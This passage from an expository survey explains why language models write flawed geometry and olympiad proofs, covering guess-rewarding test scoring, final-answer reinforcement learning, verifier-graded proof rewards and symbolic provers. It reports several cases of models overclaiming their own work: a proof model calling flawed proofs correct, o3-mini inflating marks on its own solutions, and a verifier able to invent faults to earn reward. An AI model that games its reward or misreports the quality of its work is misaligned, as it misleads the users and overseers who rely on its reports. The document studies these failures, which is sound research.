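In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training does not remove the guesses. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1. Any guess that has a chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know".

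They examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include MATH and Omni-MATH, two collections of competition problems. The tenth gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still favour an answer containing falsehoods over "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to choose ones that encourage guessing.

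Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as admitting to not knowing, and one with a 10% chance has an expected score of −2.6. This is a rescaled version of the abstention rule described earlier, with λ = 1 − t.

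The calculation proves that such tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused the models' behaviour. Kalai and colleagues base the causal link on a survey of tests and did not compare two models trained under different scoring rules. They do reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

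For proofs, the argument also requires a grader that sometimes gives marks to a false proof. A perfect grader would give it none, so a model that could tell its proof was false would gain nothing by submitting it. Language models used as graders often do give marks to false proofs. Even with a perfect grader, however, submitting a doubtful proof would not lower the model's score.

### Rewarding the final answer

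The argument from final-answer rewards also has three premises:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a solution when its final answer is right, whatever its steps.
- Some right answers come from invalid steps, and training then makes those steps more likely.
- A proof problem has no final answer to score, so training of this kind gives a model no practice in writing valid proofs.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can reward invalid steps when only the final answer is scored. The model writes several solutions to one problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a problem asks for an angle, and a solution scores 1 for the right value and 0 for a wrong one. If four of eight solutions give the right value, two of them through invalid steps, the average score is 0.5. Training then makes all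 four more likely, including the two flawed ones, and makes a careful solution with an arithmetic slip in its last line less likely.

Final-answer rewards still favour valid reasoning on average, because invalid steps usually lead to wrong answers. They fail to do so when a shortcut works nearly as often as a proof. Petrov and colleagues saw models check a pattern in small cases and then assert it for all cases, which is often enough to get a numerical answer but doesn't prove that the pattern holds in general.

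The same study found signs of this training in proofs. Developers typically tell models to box the final answer so that a program can find it, and many models boxed something even on USAMO problems that had no final answer. Problem 5 asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression an integer for every n. The model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but then concluded that it should give a single integer and boxed only 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes boxed an entire proof. These cases show that answer-based training affects how models write proofs, though a misplaced box is a much smaller fault than an invalid step.

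The best evidence that models often reach right answers through bad reasoning comes from *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with final-answer rewards. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers came from flawed work.

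| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Forum problems from a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |

Logical fallacies were the main error in 59.8% of the flawed solutions, and guessing, such as generalising from examples, was the main error in 34.1%. This fits the idea that training had rewarded shortcuts, but Guo, Yang and colleagues did not test the models before that training or compare them with models trained differently, so the flaws may have been there from the start. GPT-4, which is older than the reasoning models, failed on all thirty of its olympiad geometry proofs, so final-answer rewards may have let such errors persist but cannot be the original cause.

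Another objection is that models with similar answer scores differ widely in the quality of their proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only about 8%, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. If final-answer rewards inevitably ruined reasoning, Gemini's accuracy should have dropped as much as o3's.

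This objection would be decisive if OpenAI and Google had trained their two models in the same way, but neither company has published enough detail to tell. Google may have rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, or the same kind of reward may have affected the two models differently. In either case, a model's score on answers doesn't reliably indicate the quality of its proofs.

In an early experiment that separated the two kinds of reward more cleanly, though on far easier material, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school word problems with feedback either on the final answer or on each step. Their paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, reports that both methods gave similar rates of wrong answers, but that getting correct steps required feedback on the steps or a learned scoring model that imitated it. Their best result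 cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the previous best result, which did not come from their own answer-trained model.

### Rewarding the proof itself

If final-answer rewards cause bad proofs, rewarding good proofs should help. But then every practice proof must be graded, and human experts are too slow to grade them all. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade them.

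Mathematicians marked a sample of machine-written proofs for a set of 17,503 olympiad-style problems. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. A language model, the verifier, was then trained to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's mark. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the expert's.

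The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving the right mark and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

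The verifier's marks then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. At first, when this model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for honest assessment as well. If the verifier gives the proof a mark s, the model gives itself a mark s′, and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment a score q, the reward is

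0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) q.

The table shows the reward when q is 1.

| Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that produces a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. If a proof can only be perfect or worthless, claiming success gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of a perfect proof is above 50%, which matches a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. The rating appears in a separate assessment after the proof, so the proof itself can still sound confident.

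The marking rules also discourage invented lemmas. A proof that relies on a result from a paper, even a real one, cannot get the full score of 1 unless it also proves that result, so a made-up citation cannot replace a missing step.

Shao and colleagues tested the finished model on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national contest, 24 of them in geometry. With one attempt at a time, it scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject, including geometry. But the proofs were graded by the same verifier used in its training, which may have favoured its style. In a more independent test, human experts confirmed its full solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, including the geometry problem. Those solutions came from an extensive search with many rounds of checking and revision, so they do not show how much training alone contributed. On problems it did not fully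 solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs, as the reward for honesty should encourage it to do.

### Before and after

Qu and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison because they measured one small model at each stage. The original model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote proofs with obvious flaws such as circular reasoning. A human evaluator attributed these flaws to too much training on final answers. The researchers first trained the model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then used GRPO to reward its own proofs, with a language model marking 16 attempts at each problem according to a detailed scheme. The table gives average scores in percent, and Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

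| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After rewards for proofs | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation nearly doubled one proof score and greatly raised the other, but hardly changed the share of right answers. The original model must therefore have been held back more by poor proof writing than by an inability to solve problems, as we would expect from the argument about final-answer rewards. The result also shows that imitation can make proofs better or worse, depending on what the model imitates.

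The effect of the rewards is less clear. They raised one proof score by almost 12 points and left the other unchanged. They also raised the answer score by 10 points, so some of the improvement in proofs may come from solving more problems. The final stage also trained the model to continue from summaries of its earlier progress, which another model wrote during training. It also shortened the overly long outputs that imitation had produced. A cleaner test would reward one copy of a model for answers and another for proofs, with the same problems and the same amount of training.

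Geometry exposed a weakness in the automatic grading. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator check a sample of the proofs Gemini had graded. Their marks differed substantially only on a solution to the 2025 IMO geometry problem, written with extra rounds of revision. The evaluator rejected its long computation because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The trained model still strongly preferred computation in geometry, so rewarding proofs had not taught it to look for synthetic ones.

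Training models to write proofs can also make their errors harder to see. The same evaluator found that Nomos-1, a larger model trained this way, wrote concisely in a style that could seem elegant but hid mistakes.

Later projects have combined both kinds of reward. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes training that first rewards right answers and then uses DeepSeekMath-V2 to mark whole solutions as acceptable or not, even for problems with a definite answer. The training also turns recent failures into repair exercises. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes training two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on proofs by imitation and reinforcement learning. The two versions scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal, but they were combined with the original model and an extensive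 search, so the score reflects the search as well as the training.

*Milestones over Outcome* (2026) applies a related idea to geometry by rewarding a model for each checkable intermediate result as well as for the final answer. It reports better answers and more consistent reasoning, without using a separate scoring model that could make its own mistakes. Flawed reasoning can still produce a correct intermediate result, but it has to produce more correct values by luck to earn the full reward.

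### When the verifier is wrong

Rewarding proofs helps only as far as the verifier can recognise bad ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had checked. The proofs concerned university mathematics, not olympiad geometry, and the selection favoured ones that were hard to judge. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5's rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55% when a rejection also had to identify the real fault.

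If GPT-5.5 marked a model's practice proofs at these rates, and 30% of the proofs were valid, about 44% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed. Training would make all the accepted proofs more likely, reinforcing any invalid step that the verifier tended to miss, so the argument against final-answer rewards would apply to proof rewards too.

One defence is to accept a proof only if it passes several separate checks. Kong and colleagues use eight, because a single check often misses a subtle error. But if each check had an independent 79% chance of passing a valid proof, only 15% of valid proofs would pass all eight, so the method needs a verifier that rarely rejects valid proofs. When they trained their own verifier, they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of valid work so that it would not learn to reject nearly everything.

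## Explanations from how a model works through a problem: the figure, the known conclusion and the missing check

A flawed proof may also come from how a model works through a particular problem, not only from what it learned to write in training. The model may rely on a false configuration, choose its steps to suit a conclusion it already has, or fail to check what it has written. One flawed proof can fit several of these explanations.

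### Working without a reliable figure

An accurate drawing of the isosceles puzzle shows one perpendicular landing beyond the end of its side. A model that works from text alone has no such drawing, so if it gets the configuration wrong, it has only its own sentences to check against.

Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025), in *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, gave models geometry problems in words and formal notation, without the figures, and found errors that fit this explanation. In one example, angle BOD at the centre of a circle was the sum of BOA and AOD, but the model took AOD to be the sum of BOD and BOA. Such mistakes were rarer on straight lines, where the formal description states which points lie on each line and so supplies what a figure would have shown. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but the paper gives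 no counts for this difference, and arcs may be harder than lines.

Giving the model a figure helps only if the model can read it. *GeoBench* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,021 four-option multiple-choice questions about problems from a program that verifies every deduction. In one task, the model had to pick the length or other number shown in the figure, and in another, a relation, such as three points lying on a line. In a planning task, the model was given the conclusion and had to pick what must be established just before it.

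| | Reading a number | Reading a relation | Planning the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 81.0% | 74.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 60.0% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 75.0% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.5% | 46.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 23.0% | 57.5% |
| Random choice | 24.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the wrong relation on 40% of the questions, and GPT-4o did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues, who also gave their models figures, found that misread figures and faulty logic were the main causes of error, ahead of missing knowledge and miscalculation.

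But misreading may matter less for proofs than these scores suggest. In the planning task, the text already contained everything the figure showed. When Feng and colleagues removed the figure, the score of one large open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell only from 77% to 75%. They also compared about a dozen models' scores on each task with how often those models found the right final answer to a full problem. The rank correlation was 0.76 for reading relations, 0.40 for reading numbers, 0.89 for planning the last step and 0.98 for spotting an irrelevant premise. Models that plan well also tend to be better at everything else, so these correlations do not prove that better planning leads to more right answers.

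*GeoChallenge* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores with and without figures more widely. Each of its 908 test problems lists four statements, one or more of which may be true, and a solver has to select exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The text describes the configuration completely, so in principle a solver doesn't need the figure.

| Solver | With figure | Text only |
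|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 94.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 14.0% |

The paper prints identical scores for o3 with figures and o3-mini without them, which is probably a mistake, so the table leaves out both.

Without the figure, the human testers lost 52 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost fewer than six. Gemini 3 Pro gained almost 13, though responses that ran out of space or gave no clear choice counted as wrong, which may have affected its scores with and without the figure differently. The human drop overstates how much a proof needs a figure, because the testers had three minutes per problem and could judge many of the statements by eye when they had the figure.

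These results could mean that models don't need figures, or that they need them but read them too poorly to benefit. The low scores for reading relations support the second explanation, but some models do well without any figure. A version of Qwen3 that received only text scored 75.6%, close to the best score with figures, which was 75.9% from GPT-5-nano.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They trained a version of AlphaGeometry2's language model that received the figure as an image. On its own, this version solved no more IMO problems than the text version. They suggest that olympiad figures are too crowded and that cutting an image into patches loses spatial information. They also point out that many contestants solve hard geometry problems with complex numbers or trigonometry,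 which don't require a picture.

Neither benchmark isolates the facts that cause false configurations. Feng and colleagues made the wrong options about relations by negating true ones, for example by stating that three collinear points are not collinear. Zhang and colleagues altered conclusions about equal lengths, parallel lines and ratios. A better test for this purpose would include the question of whether E lies between A and B, then check whether the models that answer it wrongly also write proofs that depend on the wrong answer.

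### Plotting the figure with code

A model that can run programs could draw the figure itself. Feng and colleagues tested CodePlot, which plots figures in Python while it reasons. It scored 38.5% at reading relations and 41.5% at planning the last step, and it scored below o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all six tasks. Plotting may still have helped, because Feng and colleagues did not test the same model without plots, and the underlying model may have been weaker than the other four.

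A plot is another image that the model could misread. Printing coordinates avoids this problem. In the isosceles puzzle with B at (0, 0) and A at (0, 8), a program would print E's coordinates as (0, −1), so E cannot lie between A and B.

How many examples a program needs to expose a false assumption depends on how often the assumption happens to hold. Any one example would expose o3-mini's assumption that C lies outside the circle AFP, because it is never true. O4-mini's assumption in the inscribed-angle proof, that the centre O lies inside angle ACB, is harder to catch. Suppose A and B are 150° apart on the circle and the program places C at random on the longer arc, which measures 210°. The assumption holds whenever the point opposite C falls on the shorter arc, which has a probability of 150/210, or about 71%. A program that checked one random figure would therefore probably miss the error.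 With three figures it would miss the error about 36% of the time, and with ten only about 3%.

Code can catch many false configurations if the model tests the right statement. In the isosceles proof the assumption is unstated, so the model would first have to identify it. Examples can refute a statement, but finding O inside the angle in ten of them does not prove that O is always inside.

### Reasoning towards a known conclusion

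When a problem states its conclusion, a model that cannot find a valid proof can still write steps that end with that conclusion.

Fu and colleagues found signs of this in *GeoLaux*. Nearly all the models gave faultless working more often on multiple-choice questions than on calculation problems without options, and much less often on proofs than on either. Fu and colleagues suggest that a list of options guides a model, whereas a stated conclusion makes it careless about the steps. They describe two proofs in which the models used obviously false intermediate steps to fit the required conclusion.

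Reasoning backwards is a normal part of geometry. In Problem 4 of the 2025 USAMO, the goal was to prove that x + y = 2c, and the power of D gave xy = −bc. If both equations hold, the power of B must be

(x + b)(y + b) = −bc + 2bc + b² = b(b + c).

A careful solver treats this as something to prove and looks for an independent reason why BF · BA = b(b + c), which the circle with diameter AC provides. A careless solver writes "BF · BA = b(b + c) by power of a point" without introducing the second circle, so the proof has a gap.

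Adjusting a step to suit the conclusion does more harm if the solver has already made a mistake, because it adds a second mistake that hides the first. Suppose the solver forgot the minus sign and wrote xy = bc. The same backward calculation would then require BF · BA = b(b + 3c), which is false. A solver working forwards would get the correct value of BF · BA, fail to reach the conclusion, and have a reason to look for the earlier mistake.

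Two errors that cancel out in a proof can come from a single mistake about the figure, even when they look like adjustments made to reach the known conclusion. O4-mini's inscribed-angle proof made two false statements that together led to the correct theorem. Both statements are true if O is inside triangle ABC, so wrongly placing O there explains both errors without supposing that the model adjusted either one. The model's knowledge of the conclusion is a better explanation for a step that is false in every figure and serves only to produce the last line.

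*GeoLaux* uses different problems for its proofs and its calculations, which weakens the comparison. The proofs may have been harder, or may have needed more of the synthetic reasoning that models found difficult. Models also write flawed derivations when they aren't given the answer. In tests by Sultan and colleagues, o1 had to find a number and prove it. Without help from similar solved problems, it found the right number for 45 of 50 problems but wrote a valid proof for only 26. Some proofs failed because of notation, and o1 may have guessed a number first and then argued towards it, so this result does not rule out backward reasoning.

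A direct test would give three copies of a model the same geometry problem and change only the stated conclusion. The first would be asked to prove that C is the midpoint of XY, the second to find the ratio of CX to CY, and the third to prove the false claim that CX is twice CY. If stating the conclusion causes the model to write invalid steps to reach it, the first copy should write more of these steps than the second, and the third should often produce a "proof" of the false claim.

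### How small error rates add up

As the earlier 20-step example showed, small error rates add up over a proof. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being invalid, a proof with n steps is flawless with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 55% for 30 steps and 30% for 60. Catching and repairing half the errors would raise the 30-step probability from 55% to 74%, and catching and repairing 90% of them would raise it to 94%.

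Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A false configuration can cause several invalid steps in one proof, as it did in o4-mini's. Suppose 1,000 proofs of 30 steps contain 600 invalid steps in total, again a rate of 2%. If the invalid steps always occur in groups of three within a proof, at most 200 proofs are flawed, so at least 80% are flawless, compared with 55% if errors were independent.

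Steps also differ in difficulty. If 29 steps each have a 0.1% chance of being invalid and the remaining one has a 44% chance, the proof is flawless about 54% of the time. This is almost the same as in the independent case, but here the proof's length hardly matters, and a checker would do best to concentrate on the hard step. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees described proofs that failed at such a step.

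The results in *GeoLaux* do not follow the simple formula either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working was faultless on 76.2% of problems with 5 to 8 steps, 76.0% of those with 9 to 12, and 50.0% of longer ones. A constant error rate per step would have produced a clear fall between the first two groups. The formula therefore cannot predict how often a given model will fail.

### Can a language model check a proof?

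Compounding errors matter less if the model can find them. A sceptic would say it cannot, because the check is only more predicted text from the same network. There was good evidence for this view in early 2025.

Mahdavi and colleagues took olympiad problems that the models had failed and paired each wrong solution, which contained an obvious fallacy, with a correct one from the Art of Problem Solving website. The models first judged solutions one at a time, then saw both together, knowing that exactly one was right.

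| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Right choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

Three of the five models accepted wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that language models cannot verify solutions written by language models. Style may explain part of the result, though, because the wrong solutions came from models and the correct ones from a human forum, where writers often leave routine details to the reader. A model that marked down short explanations would reject many of the correct solutions.

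The conclusion did not hold for later models. In the Open Proof Corpus, where models wrote all the proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged proofs with up to 90.8% accuracy (another measurement in the same study, cited earlier, is 89.3%). They compare this with 90.4% for humans, the rate at which two human judges agreed. The comparison is fair because GPT-5's accuracy is also measured as agreement with a human verdict. But if GPT-5 tends to miss the same subtle errors as the humans, its true accuracy is lower than measured.

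Models can also help human judges find errors. Partway through the project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing the judges o4-mini's list of possible faults, without its verdict. The judges reported working faster and finding errors more accurately. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, so the lists do not seem to have biased them.

One *GeoBench* task measures whether a solver can recognise an unhelpful step rather than an invalid one, so its low scores don't show that models still cannot find errors. The model sees a line of reasoning that ends in the wrong place and must identify the first erroneous step. The steps came from a program that verifies its deductions, so they all appear to be valid, and the "error" is the point where the reasoning leaves the route to the goal. The best model scored 27.9%, barely above chance, and the human experts scored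 only 52.9%.

A model that judges other proofs well may still misjudge its own. If it places O inside the angle when it writes a proof, it may well do so again when it rereads the proof. In an extreme example, o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions inflated marks.

Even so, a check can improve the final result. In the selection experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues, standard ways of choosing the best of several attempts by o4-mini raised its success rate by ten percentage points, and comparing the attempts in pairs raised it by about twice as much. The better proofs were already among the attempts, so the original failure was partly a failure to select them.

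DeepSeekMath-V2 and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia include such checks, but Aletheia still submitted some wrong solutions. By 2026, a model's checks were often useful but did not guarantee a correct solution.

### Adding an outside checker

Sultan and colleagues tested the effect of having a separate program check a model's proofs, using 50 geometry problems at the level of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. For each problem, the model had to find a number, such as a length, and write a proof in a formal notation, with every line applying a theorem from a fixed list of 196.

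The checker uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and logical conditions can all be true at once. The checker is not given the correct answer, and it accepts a proof only if every theorem's premises are already available and the steps imply the model's numerical answer. Otherwise it describes the first error, and the model tries again. The model had up to three starts, with up to five tries in each.

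Before the model begins, the system replaces all names and numbers in the problem with placeholders, searches for solved problems with a similar structure, and shows the model five of them with their proofs. It also shortens the dictionary to the theorems used in the 100 most similar problems, about 27 on average. In the runs without this help, the model received five random solved problems and the whole dictionary.

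| Model | Neither, one try | Similar problems, one try | Checker, one start | Both, one start | Checker, three starts | Both, three starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10% | 48% | 38% | 68% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 48% | 58% | 74% | 72% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 60% | 58% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 64% | 80% | 96% | 88% | 96% |

When o1 had the checker and three starts, adding similar problems raised its correct proofs from 26 to 40 out of 50. With a single start and no similar problems, adding the checker raised o1 from 5 correct proofs to 19 and GPT-5 from 22 to 40. Some of the improvement with the checker may come from the extra tries rather than the feedback. The study did not include a run with five tries and no feedback, which would have separated the two effects.

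Part of the models' difficulty was choosing the right theorem. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash similar problems and the full theorem dictionary raised its first-try score only from 22% to 30%. Replacing the full dictionary with the shortened one raised the score to 48%, whereas a random selection of theorems of the same size gave 32%. The benefit therefore came from having the relevant theorems, not just from having fewer to read.

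The checker sorts errors into three tiers:

- Syntax violation: the proof names a theorem that is not in the dictionary, or applies one to the wrong kind of objects.
- Premise violation: the proof applies a theorem before establishing its conditions.
- Goal not reached: the steps contain no error but do not determine the answer, or they lead to a different one.

In one premise violation, AD was perpendicular to BD and D lay on line AC, so triangle BCD had a right angle at D. The model used a theorem that required the right angle to be at C. In one case of an unreached goal, the model gave 55° for an angle, but its steps allowed any value between 0° and 180°. A reader of an ordinary proof might not have noticed that nothing supported the number.

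For o1, syntax violations were the most common errors and premise violations the least common, and Sultan and colleagues report similar trends for the other models. Many of o1's proofs failed because of the unfamiliar notation, so its first-try score of 10% does not mean that the other 90% contained bad geometry. The models usually corrected the notation after feedback, but premise violations often remained after several rounds. Premise violations most resemble invalid steps in an ordinary proof, so telling a model where its reasoning fails does not always enable it to find a valid step.

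The checker cannot derive an angle from its cosine, so it cannot confirm some valid proofs. The study also used school-level problems with numerical answers, so it does not show how much such feedback would help with olympiad proofs.

### Whole proofs checked step by step

AlphaGeometry2's language models are trained on complete proofs, but the system normally uses them only to suggest auxiliary constructions. Chervonyi and colleagues therefore tested whether the models could write the proofs too. They had the models write 32 proofs in AlphaGeometry's formal language for each IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024.

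A program then checked every step on its own. It gave a fresh copy of the symbolic engine only the premises that the step cited and allowed it to use only the rule that the step named. If the engine derived the step's conclusion, and the conclusion was also numerically true in the figure, the step counted as verified. Otherwise, the program assigned one of these errors:

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
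| Wrong grammar | The step breaks the rules of the formal language |
| Theorem name | The named theorem does not exist |
| Step reference | The step cites an earlier step that does not exist |
| Point not found | The step uses a point that does not exist or has an invalid construction |
| Invalid auxiliary point | The added point is impossible, such as the intersection of two parallel lines |
| Numerical error | The engine fails because of numerical instability |
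| Unverified | The cited premises do not imply the conclusion under the named rule |

The models rarely broke the rules of the language, and most of their steps were either verified or, in the researchers' words, "correct but unverified". This does not show that most steps were valid, because a statement can be true in the figure without following from the premises cited for it. Readers are also least likely to notice this kind of error, because the statement matches an accurate drawing.

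Although many of their steps were acceptable, the models could not produce complete proofs without further tuning. We would expect this from the compounding calculation, but missing constructions are another likely cause. When a model suggested only its most likely construction and the engine did all the deducing, the pair solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed an added point. With 32 varied suggestions per problem, they solved 9. Such guessing is safe with the engine because a useless point uses some computing time but cannot put a false statement into the proof.

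Larger models did no better than smaller ones at writing valid steps. Chervonyi and colleagues saw the results as a sign that language models might eventually work without outside tools, but thought the tools would remain essential until models were faster and stopped inventing things. Other language models wrote complete proofs at the 2025 IMO, so the failure to write whole proofs was specific to these models.

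## How symbolic provers guarantee each step

In normal use, AlphaGeometry2's symbolic engine makes every deduction. Each step is valid because the engine applies only valid rules, which a mathematician can check once, before the program runs.

### Soundness, completeness and true assumptions

A rule is sound if its conclusion is true in every figure where its premises are true. A prover is sound if everything it derives from a set of assumptions is true in every figure that satisfies them. A prover that uses only sound rules is itself sound. In any figure that satisfies the assumptions, the first statement it derives must be true, so the next must be true as well, and so on to the end of the proof.

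A symbolic prover that uses only sound rules cannot derive a false lemma. For example, the false version of Newton's theorem places the circumcentre of a cyclic quadrilateral on the line through the midpoints of its diagonals. A language model can write that statement anywhere in a proof, but a symbolic prover can include it only if a rule produces it. Sound rules cannot produce it, because the quadrilateral used earlier as a counterexample satisfies all of the false theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion, and anything sound rules derive from those assumptions must be true of that quadrilateral.

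A prover is complete for a class of statements if it can derive every statement in the class that follows from the assumptions. Completeness and soundness do not imply each other, since a program that never proves anything is sound and one that accepts every statement is complete. Even a complete prover may need more time or memory than any computer has.

Soundness also does not make the assumptions true. If someone gives a sound prover the isosceles puzzle and adds the assumption that the feet E and F both lie inside their sides, the prover can derive AB = AC by valid steps. The triangle with sides of 8 and 10 is not a counterexample, because it does not satisfy the added assumption.

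### Listing everything that follows

One half of AlphaGeometry's engine is a deductive database. Its rules all have the form "if P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ, then Q", where each P and Q is a simple statement about named points. The original system has only nine kinds of statement, which Chervonyi and colleagues list. These statements cover equal lengths, parallel and perpendicular lines, equal angles and ratios, points on a common line or circle, and angles or ratios with a given value, so the notation cannot express an appeal to a well-known result.

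In the simple demonstration by Trinh and colleagues, the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Once the language model has added D, the midpoint of BC, two deductions finish the proof:

1. AB = AC, BD = DC and AD = AD, so triangles ABD and ACD are congruent and angle ABD equals angle DCA.
2. B, D and C lie on one line, so these two angles are the triangle's angles at B and C.

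The other half of the engine does algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. It writes each equality as a linear equation and solves the whole system by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it deduces that b = d, since both are halfway between a and c. It handles ratios by taking logarithms, which turns AB/CD = EF/GH into the linear equation log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

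The two halves could together prove that P lies on the circle through A, B and C, the lemma called well known in one solution to the 2025 USAMO problem. The following derivation is an illustration, not the program's own output. Here s(BC) is the direction of the line BC, measured as an angle from a fixed line. Directions that differ by 180° count as equal, because turning a line by 180° gives the same line.

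1. H is the orthocentre, so s(BH) = s(AC) + 90°. The line AP is the altitude from A, so s(AP) = s(BC) + 90°.
2. P is the mirror image of H in BC, so s(BP) − s(BC) = s(BC) − s(BH).
3. Substituting for s(BH) gives s(BP) − s(BC) = s(BC) − s(AC) − 90°. The equation for s(AP) gives s(AP) − s(AC) = s(BC) − s(AC) + 90°. The right-hand sides differ by 180°, so the two angles are equal.
4. The angle from BC to BP therefore equals the angle from AC to AP. By a rule of the database, A, B, C and P lie on one circle.

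In the numerical triangle, with A at (0, 2), B at (−1, 0) and C at (2, 0), both angles are 135°.

The engine alternates between its two parts until neither produces anything new, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote the engine and cut the average time on a set of 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

The engine also records the reasons for each statement, so it can work backwards from the goal and keep only the premises it needed. Trinh and colleagues discovered this way that their translation of Problem 1 from the 2004 IMO contained an unnecessary condition. P, B and C lie on one line even if the point O is not the midpoint of BC. The original problem also places P between B and C, which the more general proof does not guarantee.

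### Directed angles and signed lengths

The derivation above doesn't specify which side of BC the point P is on, though it would have to with ordinary angles. A chord of a circle subtends equal angles at two other points on the circle if they are on the same side of the chord, and angles that add up to 180° if they are on opposite sides. Directed angles are measured from one line to another and ignore multiples of 180°, so one rule covers both cases.

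Directed angles would also have prevented o4-mini's mistake in the inscribed-angle proof, where it added two angles instead of subtracting them. With A, B and C at 0°, 80° and 100° around the circle, the angle from CA to CO is −40° and the angle from CO to CB is 80°, which add up to the correct angle at C, 40°. The same addition works when O is inside the angle, so the writer does not have to know whether O is inside or outside it.

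Signed lengths do the same for points on a line. The equation AB = AE + EB holds wherever E lies on the line AB, if EB is negative when it points back towards A. In the isosceles puzzle, AE and AF are both 9, but EB is −1 and FC is 1. The congruent triangles show only that EB and FC have the same size, so the proof can no longer conclude that AB = AC.

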